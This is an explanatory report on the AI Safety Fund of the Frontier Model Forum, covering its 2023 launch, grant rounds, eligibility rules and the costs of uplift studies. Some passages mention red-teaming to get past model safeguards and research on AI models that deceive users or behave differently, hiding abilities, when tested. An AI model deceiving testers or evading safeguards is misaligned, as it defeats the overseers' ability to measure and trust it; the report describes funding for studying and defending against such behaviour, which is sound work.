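# The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum: its grants for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

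## Why AI companies set up a fund for outside testing in 2023

The AI Safety Fund (the Fund) is a pool of more than $10 million that pays researchers outside the leading AI companies to test advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. It has made two rounds of grants. The first began in 2024 and gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Those figures come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body that the same four companies founded in July 2023, and it has run the Fund directly since 2025.

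### What counts as a test

The Fund focuses on frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot why a laboratory experiment failed and have a biologist grade the answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models with each other or with people. The Virology Capabilities Test, which one of the Fund's grantees built, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave in harmful or unintended ways to find its weaknesses. Google DeepMind used a second language model to red-team its Gopher model, generating about 500,000 opening questions that drew offensive replies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's October 2023 brief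 *What is red teaming?*

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) describes a biological example in which one group gets an AI model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The gap between the groups' results gives a rough idea of how much risk the model adds beyond that of web search.

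In a third-party evaluation, people outside the company assess its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives an example in its August 2025 instalment on outside assessment. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, an outside team could rerun the tests behind that result with the same prompts and scoring. Outsiders can also use their own methods, which is closer to what the Fund set out to pay for.

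The stage at which a test happens also matters. The Forum's taxonomy separates tests of a model's full capability, which testers generally run before the developer adds safeguards, from tests of whether the safeguards work. To find the upper limit of a capability, testers may retrain the model or give it extra tools. Someone with an ordinary customer account usually can't remove the safeguards, so if they fail to get dangerous help from a public chatbot, they learn mostly about the safeguards and little about what the model could do without them.

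### Why outside testing needed money

By the spring of 2023, researchers inside the companies were making the case for this kind of testing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits, called for tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at offensive hacking or manipulation, and whether it would tend to use them for harm. The results would guide decisions about training, release and security, and keep policymakers informed. But policymakers who have only the developer's results must trust that they are accurate.

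In 2023, testing of AI models was mostly organized by the companies that built them or planned to use them. All the case studies in the Forum's red-teaming brief describe companies examining models that they had built or, in Microsoft's case, wanted to use in its products. Microsoft assigned more than 20 of its own specialists to test OpenAI's raw GPT-4 model, and later more than 50 to test Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test early versions of GPT-4. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts. It taught them how to get around its models' safeguards and gave them a private interface without the usual monitoring.

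Outsiders did take part, but OpenAI picked the experts and the areas of risk, and it published the summary of what they found. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, complained about this arrangement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave the day after the Fund's launch. He said the only people testing the safety of AI were "the very organisations developing it", and the public should not rely on "them marking their own homework". OpenAI's 41 outside experts are a counterexample if his claim is taken literally, but he was right that the developers controlled the testing.

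The same case studies suggest why testing is expensive. The brief doesn't include prices, but most of these exercises relied mainly on specialists' time. If only a practising virologist can answer a question, a practising virologist has to write it, and preferably a few others check it. Uplift studies also need human participants. Even rerunning a developer's existing tests takes substantial time and computing power, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025.

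There was also no settled method that a newcomer could use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature", with little scientific consensus to draw on. An outside group therefore had to work out how to measure a risk before it could report on any model, and the developers are the only obvious paying customers for that work.

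The Forum's 2025 report on outside assessment still found few organisations able to do it rigorously and securely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the American CAISI and the British AISI. The field was probably even smaller in October 2023, when the British institute did not yet exist. Sunak announced it in the same speech.

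Outside testers lacked more than money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists problems of finance, capacity and information, and a grant can ease the first two far more easily than the third. According to the literature that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessors still had roughly the same access as the public as of January 2026.

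That has begun to change, for reasons that have little to do with grants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois law, SB 315, now include third-party evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised, under public and political pressure, to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. None of this existed in 2023, when the companies' promises to outside testers were voluntary and fairly vague.

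### The commitments of July 2023

Those promises date from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, according to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). All four of the Fund's corporate backers signed. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments, which the companies intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the most advanced models at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

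Three of the eight commitments are relevant to the Fund. In the first, companies promised internal and external red-teaming for risks including biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. In the second, they promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The fourth deals with outsiders who find faults in a company's systems.

The four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed enabling "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety" among its aims and promised an early focus on a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Testers and academics could not join on those terms, although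 the companies said they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. The announcement left the Forum's charter and funding for later and contained nothing about grants.

When the grants came, the companies presented them as a way of keeping the fourth White House commitment, which they fit only loosely. Short summaries, such as the American National Standards Institute's (ANSI, 2023), describe a pledge to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in the companies' systems, which could cover almost any support for outside researchers. The full text is much more specific, committing companies to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The official fact sheet, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments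 from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, likewise explains the pledge by the need for a robust reporting mechanism, since some problems may persist after release.

The Fund fits better under the first commitment, in which the companies also promised to advance research on red-teaming and to draw on independent experts, because it pays for research and is neither a bounty nor a reporting channel. It can help outsiders find problems, but grantees still need somewhere to report them. The companies seem to have recognised this, because the announcement that launched the Fund also mentions separate work on a process for AI developers to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

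### The launch of 25 October 2023

The four companies announced the Fund on 25 October 2023 in a joint text, published on OpenAI's site as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). They also named the Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Aaron Hurst's *$10m AI Safety Fund launched by GenAI consortium* placed the news in the lead-up to the global AI safety summit that Britain hosted the following week.

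The companies argued that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly over the past year and that new academic research into safety was needed. The Fund would support independent researchers around the world, at universities, research institutions and startups. It would mainly fund new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for the "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". The companies expected the results to raise safety and security standards and to inform the controls that industry, governments and civil society would need. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, would administer the money with help from an advisory committee. A call for proposals would follow "within the next few months", and grants shortly after.

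Besides the four companies, the announcement named four donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. According to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, lists Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt, as do later donor lists. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, according to its chronology, but neither appears among the Fund's supporters.

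The launch text does not show how much of the total came from the companies and how much from philanthropy. It describes "over $10 million in initial funding", with further contributions expected from other partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, still puts the figure at over $10 million, but the Forum's annual report from the same month calls the Fund a $12 million initiative. Later contributions may account for the difference, but the report does not explain it. Meserole writes in the letter at the front of the report that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through the Fund, while the two announced rounds total about $9.2 million.

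### Was $10 million a lot?

Reuters (2023) reported the figure without comment. The technology site Gizmodo called it "paltry" and compared it with the billions that Microsoft had put into OpenAI and the $4 billion that Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. Amazon's investment was 400 times the size of the Fund. Gizmodo also dismissed the whole effort as a way for the companies to carry on as before.

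Parts of that article are unreliable. It describes the Fund as relying on the companies' existing teams, but the announcement promised the money to independent researchers. It also treats the Forum's planned advisory board as the Fund's. Its complaint about the Fund's size is stronger. The sum was small for four companies of this wealth and small compared with public money. In his speech the next day, Sunak put Britain's investment in its AI safety taskforce at £100 million, more than ten times the Fund at the exchange rate of the time.

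The Fund looks larger when compared with the organisations that do this work. It held several times the annual operating revenue of its parent body, the Forum, which was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next. Grants across the two rounds average about $400,000 per recipient. That is probably enough for a small specialist team to write one benchmark or run one modest study, and the Fund did not have to build a company or a government institute.

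## The first grants, 2024: invited projects on evaluation and red-teaming

The Fund announced its first grants in April 2024, six months after its launch. At the launch, the companies had promised a call for proposals, but this round had no open call. Meridian Prime, the Meridian Institute affiliate that administered the Fund, wrote in an announcement republished by the Frontier Model Forum that the money would go to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers the Fund had approached itself. They were to find new ways of measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, through evaluations, red-teaming or benchmarks. Open calls would follow in later rounds.

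The invited researchers apparently still had to apply in some form, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the Fund had "recently solicited an initial round of proposals". Neither text says how Meridian chose the researchers, how many it approached, or whether it turned any of them down.

The round was narrower than the open calls Meridian planned for later, in which the Fund would give priority to identifying serious risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting safeguards in place. The first grants were only for ways of measuring risk. That was a reasonable place to start in a field with no settled methods, since nobody can judge whether a safeguard has reduced a risk without measuring it.

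Meridian also promised to name the recipients on the Fund's website in July and to publish their research results there. The names appeared in November 2024, four months late.

### $4 million for 12 recipients

The first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The Frontier Model Forum does not break the total down in its annual report, so individual grants may have been much larger or smaller.

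Grants in the second round were larger, at about $473,000 per recipient. Meridian was already planning larger grants by the end of 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, planned grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting a year or less. The average first-round grant was just below that range. Perhaps the invited projects were smaller, or perhaps Meridian learned from them that the work costs more than it had assumed.

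Other philanthropists were spending far more on the same kind of work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and use them to monitor AI systems. That is more than nine times the Fund's whole first round. METR's share, about $17 million, is roughly 50 times the Fund's average grant.

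The Fund was a fairly small funder even within its speciality, though it spread its money over more groups. This matters in a field where few organisations can do the work. A few hundred thousand dollars would have made little difference to METR after October 2024, but it could pay for most of a year's work at a small firm.

### The deployed-models rule

Meridian limited the Fund's grants to research on state-of-the-art, general-purpose models, and only to projects "researching deployed versions of those models", according to the announcement that the Frontier Model Forum republished.

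A recipient could therefore use a grant to test a public chatbot or a model that a developer sells to other businesses. The grant could not pay for work on models that a company keeps to itself, or for testing a model in the weeks before its release, when a bad result might still delay the launch or change the safeguards. Meridian did not define "deployed". A company's own staff may use a model heavily before anyone else does, which is a kind of deployment, but outsiders could access such a model only with the company's help.

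Meridian gave no reason for the rule, but the most likely one is practical. Developers decide who may see an unreleased model, so a company could stall a project to test one by not answering the researchers. Researchers who study a released model can start as soon as the money arrives, and other people can check their results on the same model. Whatever the reason, the rule was also convenient for the companies that paid into the Fund. Their money would not fund outside scrutiny at the stage when they had the most freedom to act on it, and they would not have to give the Fund's recipients access to unreleased models.

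The rule also affects what the results mean, because a released model usually has its safeguards switched on, and a refusal may hide what the model can do. To avoid this, a developer could lend recipients the released model with its safeguards removed, although it is unclear whether Meridian would have accepted that as a "deployed version". Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, without further permission, but this helps only if the model is good enough to count as state of the art.

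The restriction matters least for benchmarks. A research team can write questions and try them on released models, and a developer can later run the same questions on a model that the team will never see. Developers' safety teams can use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the Fund supported in this round, in this way. Red-teaming results are less likely to apply to other models, because a method that gets past one model's safeguards may fail on the next version.

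Research on deception probably loses the most. Suppose a team wants to train a model to deceive its users, to test whether a particular method detects the deception. Nobody has deployed that model, so on a strict reading the Fund could not pay for the experiment. The team would have to look for deception in commercial models, where it has no independent way of knowing which answers are deceptive.

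Meridian kept the rule for the open calls. In the cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund required projects to focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions" and linked to the Forum's definition, which counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

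The 12-month clause leaves more time for slow research than it appears to. Suppose a team starts work in January on the best model then available, and a rival company releases a better one in February. The newer model doesn't enter the comparison until it has been in wide use for a year, so the team's model still counts as frontier until the following February. Because projects are limited to one year, a team that starts with the best model will finish while that model still meets the definition, though most users may have switched to a newer one by then.

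### Was it right to invite the recipients?

Meridian didn't explain why it began with invitations, but speed is an obvious reason. A funder that picks its own candidates doesn't have to publish a call, wait for applications and assemble reviewers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 post *Latest from the FMF*, the two projects from this round that the Forum has described publicly, both biology benchmarks, were finished in the first half of 2025. That was 9 to 14 months after the April 2024 announcement. The open calls of November 2024 gave applicants nine weeks, and the Forum made the awards a year after the calls opened. The comparison is a little unfair to open calls, because the Fund changed administrators during that year.

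Meridian may also not have been ready to run a competition in early 2024. The November cybersecurity call contains a line left over from a May 2024 draft of the Fund's terms of reference, apparently for technical review. It seems, then, that Meridian was still working out how to judge proposals a month after it announced the first grants.

Open competitions don't have to be slow, though. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body for testing advanced AI, runs a Challenge Fund open to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad, and it promises a decision within four weeks of a full application. That is only a target, and it excludes the time needed to write the call and sift early applications. Even so, it suggests that much of the AI Safety Fund's later delay had causes other than the open format.

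The better argument for invitations is that few groups had the expertise to do this work in early 2024, and someone who knew the field could probably have listed many of them. When there is no settled method, a funder has good reason to start with people who have already thought about the problem. Invitations also avoid the risk of advertising for people who can write detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, but that can't have weighed heavily with Meridian, which issued an open call on biosecurity later the same year.

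The main drawback of inviting projects is that nobody can know what an open competition would have turned up. In the launch announcement that OpenAI published, the companies had argued that the discussion of AI safety would benefit from "a wider range of voices and perspectives", but invitations tend to go to people the funder already knows of. When the Fund later accepted open applications, it received more than 100 proposals and awarded 11 grants, the Frontier Model Forum reported in December 2025.

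A later British programme, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, drew even more interest. Its first round received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the Fund's own backers, are among the project's supporters. The project covers a different area of research and has much more money, £27 million in total, so its application numbers can't be used to estimate how many people would have applied to the Fund in early 2024. Still, given that response, it seems unlikely that any administrator could have thought of all the good candidates unaided.

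Outsiders also have less information for checking how invited projects were chosen. In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund published eight criteria for judging proposals, including feasibility, the team's qualifications and its plan for getting feedback from other researchers. It would consider applicants without a track record if their project was well scoped and promising. The April 2024 announcement contains no criteria, and a researcher without a track record was unlikely to be invited. In another of its grant programmes, the AI Security Institute used expert reviewers and an external panel, and it published the researchers' names, universities and project titles.

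The limited evidence on whether the circle of recipients was too narrow is mixed. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, the two first-round recipients that the Forum has named in its later reports, both won grants again in the second round, so the 23 grants went to at most 21 different organisations. Their success against open competition may show that Meridian chose well, but each entered that competition with a benchmark the Fund had already paid for, an advantage newcomers lacked. Two repeat winners out of 11 is not a lot in such a small field, and it would be odd for a funder to rule out groups that had delivered. The concern would be more serious if many of the other first-round recipients had also won again.

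### The recipients and their results

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum sorts the first-round projects into three themes: evaluations for biosafety, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways of identifying deceptive behaviour by AI. It doesn't give the number of projects or the amount of money for each theme. The themes differ from the categories in the April announcement, which described the kinds of method the Fund wanted and didn't mention biology or deception.

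Testing for deception also goes slightly beyond the Fund's original focus on dangerous capabilities, because it measures how a model behaves, such as whether it acts differently when it detects that someone is testing it. If a model hid its abilities from testers, the results of other tests would be unreliable too.

The Fund listed its recipients in a November 2024 update on its website. The Forum's December 2025 announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, links to that update from the words "initial cohort". Neither the announcement nor the Forum's annual report repeats the full list.

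In its later accounts, the Forum confirms only two of the 12 recipients. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, and Nemesys Insights built a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Both projects fall under biosafety. The Forum's annual report lists no recipients, project titles or results for the other two themes.

Traceable outputs are therefore confirmed for two of the 12 recipients. The other ten may also have produced work. Researchers normally thank their funders in a paper's acknowledgements, and the Forum may not have collected every paper that thanks the Fund. If the grants were all close to the average, those ten recipients received about $3.3 million, most of the money in the round. Readers can't tell from the Forum's annual report what that money paid for.

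It is also easy to credit the Fund with too much. Research groups often have several funders, so a paper by one of the Fund's recipients may have nothing to do with its grant. The Forum's June 2025 post about the two benchmarks could also cause confusion, because it describes a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biological work. The Forum named itself and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, as the trial's funders, and did not attribute it to the Fund.

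Meridian promised to publish results and listed no exceptions, but the release of some biology work has been restricted or delayed. The Frontier Model Forum describes SecureBio's questions as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, not to the general public. The Forum's annual report, which also covers the grants of November 2025, still lists the Nemesys Insights dataset and papers as "forthcoming", pending a review of information hazards, the risk that publishing something will help people do harm. The Forum used the same wording in June 2025.

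Caution is sensible here, since a detailed set of questions about biological weapons could also serve as a study guide. The Forum had come to a similar view by March 2025, when it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those to keep private. Meridian had already adjusted the AI Safety Fund's terms in the November 2024 cybersecurity call, asking for openly available results by default but letting applicants argue for limited access where openness could cause harm. The restrictions on the two biology benchmarks would have been consistent with the April announcement if it had included that exception. The exception would be harder to invoke for most work on detecting deception, because other researchers need to see a method before they can tell whether it works.

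## The open calls of winter 2024 to 2025: biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents

Meridian first opened the Fund to outside applications on 18 November 2024, with two requests for proposals, one on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity. A third, on AI agents, followed on 16 December. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

| Call | Opened | Due | Budget per project | Subjects |
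| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | Whether AI helps people make biological weapons; safeguards against that |
| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | AI-assisted hacking and fraud; forecasts of their effects |
| AI agents | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Agents' identity, behaviour and oversight; marking AI-generated media |

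Every project had to finish within a year. Meridian planned 8 to 10 grants for biosecurity and cybersecurity together, which would total $2.8 million to $6 million at the stated amounts. It gave no target for agents.

Applicants to the first two calls had one week to send in questions, and Meridian promised answers by 9 December, six weeks before the deadline. The University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC, 2024) told its researchers about the calls on 4 December, after the question period had closed. The agents call ran for 46 days, over Christmas and New Year. Meridian warned applicants to expect slow replies and referred them to its answers for the first two calls.

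### Biosecurity: tests and safeguards

In its biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund described six kinds of project, four of which would test whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon. One of the four dealt with getting hold of a pathogen, and would test whether someone could learn from a model where laboratories store dangerous viruses, how they guard them and how to get around the controls. Another would test how useful a model is as a research assistant that summarises papers, suggests ideas and works out why an experiment failed.

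The third dealt with biological design tools, specialised programs for tasks such as designing proteins. A chatbot might operate such a tool itself or explain it to a user who could not otherwise use it. Meridian wanted benchmarks and uplift studies of chatbots and these tools used together.

The fourth was about concealment. Someone making a weapon could order parts of the work from contract research companies or from cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and a model might arrange the orders so that no supplier sees their purpose. This would be awkward to test because, under the call's ethics criterion, applicants were not to mislead such companies without their informed consent, and staff who know that a test is coming will probably check orders more carefully than usual. A team could build a simulated supplier, or find a company whose managers agree to the test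 without warning the people who handle orders.

The remaining two subjects were safeguards: unlearning and tamper resistance. Developers use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, so that no prompt can bring it out. Meridian pointed out that existing methods often fail when a user words the prompt cleverly or retrains the model. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive retraining by a hostile user, and are for models whose weights anyone can download.

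Both kinds of work require a model's weights, so an outside team cannot do either on a closed commercial model. Meridian therefore loosened the deployed-models rule, but only for biosecurity, where projects had to focus on "frontier AI models, their applications, or relevant tools".

### Cybersecurity: hacking, fraud and forecasts

In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund asked for benchmarks and uplift studies of three hacking skills: finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, automating complex attack chains, and adapting existing exploit code (programs that take advantage of a known flaw). An attack chain is the whole sequence of an intrusion, such as stealing a password, using it to reach a second machine and copying a database from there. A model that can solve each step separately may still fail to link them.

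Meridian also wanted psychologists and behavioural scientists to help design tests of whether models can trick people through phishing and similar fraud, including with images and video. If AI makes attacks cheaper, there may be more of them, and Meridian wanted better methods of forecasting this effect.

The call was most specific about uplift studies. Participants had to be representative of people with relevant backgrounds and skills, and researchers needed strong comparison groups, such as people with ordinary security tools, internet access or an expert coach. The call defined an uplift study as one that compares people working alone with people helped by AI. Hardly anyone attacks a network without the internet, so a comparison with people who have no help at all would exaggerate what AI adds. A comparison with people who have an expert coach would show whether AI can replace a teacher.

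### AI agents: identity as infrastructure

Two of the five subjects in the AI Safety Fund's agents call concerned how to establish which agent is acting and whether anyone has tampered with it. Suppose an agent contacts a hotel to change a guest's booking. The hotel needs to know whose agent it is and whether the guest authorised the change, which it can't learn from a test score. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to an existing legal identity, such as that of a person or company, and distinguishes it from certification, which gives assurance about how the agent behaves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly distinguishes a credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from evidence of reliability, which has to come separately.

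Meridian asked for cryptographic protocols that give agents lasting identities, ways of detecting unauthorised changes to identity systems, and records of an agent's origin and later modifications. These are infrastructure, useful only if other people accept them. An identity protocol needs companies to issue credentials to their agents and hotels, banks and websites to check them, whereas a benchmark starts to be useful when a single developer runs it. With $500,000, a research team could write a protocol and build a prototype, but it couldn't make anyone adopt the protocol. The protocol would also work for any model, strong or weak, so it fits oddly with the rule that projects focus on frontier models.

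Even this part of the call involved some measurement, because Meridian suggested combining cryptographic identity with analysis of behaviour. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time, so its behaviour can't serve as proof of identity. Detecting that an agent has been hijacked is probably easier than establishing its identity, since a sufficiently strange action is enough, but an agent whose normal behaviour varies will set off more false alarms.

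One of the other three subjects was testing how agents respond to new situations and whether their behaviour stays stable over time, which was close to the Fund's earlier work. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways for people or other AI systems to supervise agents that do more than a person could check. For the third, Meridian wanted tests of a safeguard, to find out whether watermarks and signed records of origin on AI-generated media survive attempts to remove or forge them.

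The three calls went well beyond the "primary focus" on evaluations and red-teaming in the launch text that OpenAI published. That wording left room for other work, and Meridian had said in April 2024 that later rounds would cover safeguards, so the calls broke no promise. But only eight of their 15 subjects are tests of what AI models or agents can do or how they behave. The other seven are safeguards, oversight, infrastructure and forecasting, a wide spread for a fund that had already awarded $4 million of its roughly $10 million.

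Agent identity did turn out to be a real need. By October 2026, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the American standards agency NIST had begun work on identity and authorisation for agents, and companies were increasingly issuing agent identifiers under their own schemes. A standards agency is in a much better position than a grant recipient to get those companies to agree on a single scheme.

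### Eligibility and scoring

Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could all apply, though Meridian didn't define "mission-driven". Excluding companies would have ruled out some of the few specialists in the field, including Nemesys Insights, a limited liability company that had received a first-round grant. But a company might use the money to develop a product and sell it to the developers whose models it tests. The calls' preference for open-source licences reduces that risk, though less so for dangerous material, where applicants could argue for restricted access.

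The Fund accepted applicants from any country not under comprehensive American sanctions, according to the eligibility text for the agents call, as reproduced by the grant-listing website fundsforNGOs. That text describes researchers "affiliated with" institutions or social enterprises, so it may have been unclear whether someone working alone could apply. Applicants also had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign the Fund's standard grant agreement. Criticizing the companies behind the Fund did not disqualify applicants, since the calls describe it as independent of its funders. Meridian offered to pass strong applications to other philanthropists, which could help a team whose project cost more than the limit.

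The eight scoring criteria were nearly identical in all three calls: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. For impact, reviewers would consider whether people could use the results in practice. Under ethics, applicants needed a plan for protecting sensitive data and handling unexpected and possibly dangerous discoveries. Under equity, they had to explain how the project would advance diversity in the research community.

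Meridian didn't publish how it weighted the criteria, so an applicant couldn't tell whether a good experimental design would count for more than a good plan for open licensing. None of the criteria mentions sample size or whether a proposed test measures what it is supposed to measure. The closest is the peer review criterion, which required a plan for how other scientists would validate the findings.

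### What one year and $600,000 could buy

The Fund's grant limit would have covered a good benchmark such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which cost an estimated $0.4 million (METR, 2026). The estimate comes from a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded. He puts the cost of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million and that of the trial at $1.9 million, both more than three times the limit.

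Paying participants is a large part of the trial's cost. Mercor's recruitment advertisement for the trial, *Chemistry Specialist*, offered $333.33 a week and a $1,000 bonus for completing the study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial ran for eight weeks with 153 people. At the advertised rates, paying all of them to the end would cost about $561,000, leaving about $39,000 of a $600,000 grant for the laboratory and staff.

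A study on computers is cheaper. A team might recruit 150 people with some technical training and ask them to break into practice computer systems. Half would get AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Every figure in this budget is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' pay | 150 people, 20 hours each, $40 an hour | $120,000 |
| Recruitment and screening | 20% of participants' pay | $24,000 |
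| Specialists to write, check and grade tasks | 600 hours at $100 an hour | $60,000 |
| Research staff | Two people for a year at $130,000 each, including benefits | $260,000 |
| AI models and practice systems | Lump sum | $30,000 |
| Ethics review, legal advice and security | Lump sum | $20,000 |
| Overheads | 15% of the items above | $77,100 |
| Total | | $591,100 |

Advertised rates give some support to two of the assumptions. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* offered $40 an hour for a 16-hour remote study, and FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, aims to pay specialists about $50 to $100 an hour for work such as writing and reviewing evaluation tasks. The overhead rate is the least supported assumption, because the calls don't specify one and many American universities charge more than 50% on federal grants. With overhead at 50%, this project would cost $771,000.

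The budget is just enough for a study that can detect only fairly large differences. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it, the team has slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If AI raises the success rate only to 30%, the chance falls to about 30%. Raising it to 80% would take about 290 people in each group, whose pay alone would come to $464,000.

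The requirements in the cybersecurity call raise the cost further. A third group of 75 people, for example one working with specialised security tools, would bring the total to about $674,000. Experienced security professionals would probably want more than $40 an hour, and at $80 the original two-group study would cost about $757,000. A team could keep to 150 participants by dividing them into three groups of 50, but it would then have only about a 60% chance of detecting even a doubling from 20% to 40%.

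Standards have also become stricter since the calls. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that threshold, a trial would need about 133 people per group and a total budget of about $719,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Even a well-planned sample can turn out too small. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group, but so few participants in either group completed the laboratory work that the trial had less statistical power than planned.

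Running a study remotely saves money but makes it harder to keep the comparison group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours and that search engines now include AI. It also recommends that researchers with small samples state clearly what their study had the statistical power to show.

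The one-year limit may have been as restrictive as the money. According to METR's account, the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, including the time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026) and found that fast-changing models and large differences in people's skill with AI make results hard to interpret. Computer-based studies need no laboratory, but a team that finds in the eighth month that its tasks are too hard has little time to start again.

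METR's author thinks such trials are held back less by cost than by a shortage of good staff, especially people who can run operations. If he is right, raising the limit to $2 million would have helped less than it seems. Other funders have still set higher amounts for one-year projects. AI Forge, an American government programme for university research on AI, plans to pay from $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

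Small studies can detect large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results in both conditions. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The team used existing benchmarks, so it didn't have to write new questions. A study like this might well have fitted within the Fund's limit, but it measures how well people answer benchmark questions, and they may do much worse in a laboratory.

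### New tests, or better knowledge of tests?

Researchers call this the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A biology benchmark might be meant to measure how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory, but mostly measure how well the model answers questions written by experts. Meridian's three calls were mainly for new tests and included little on whether tests could be trusted.

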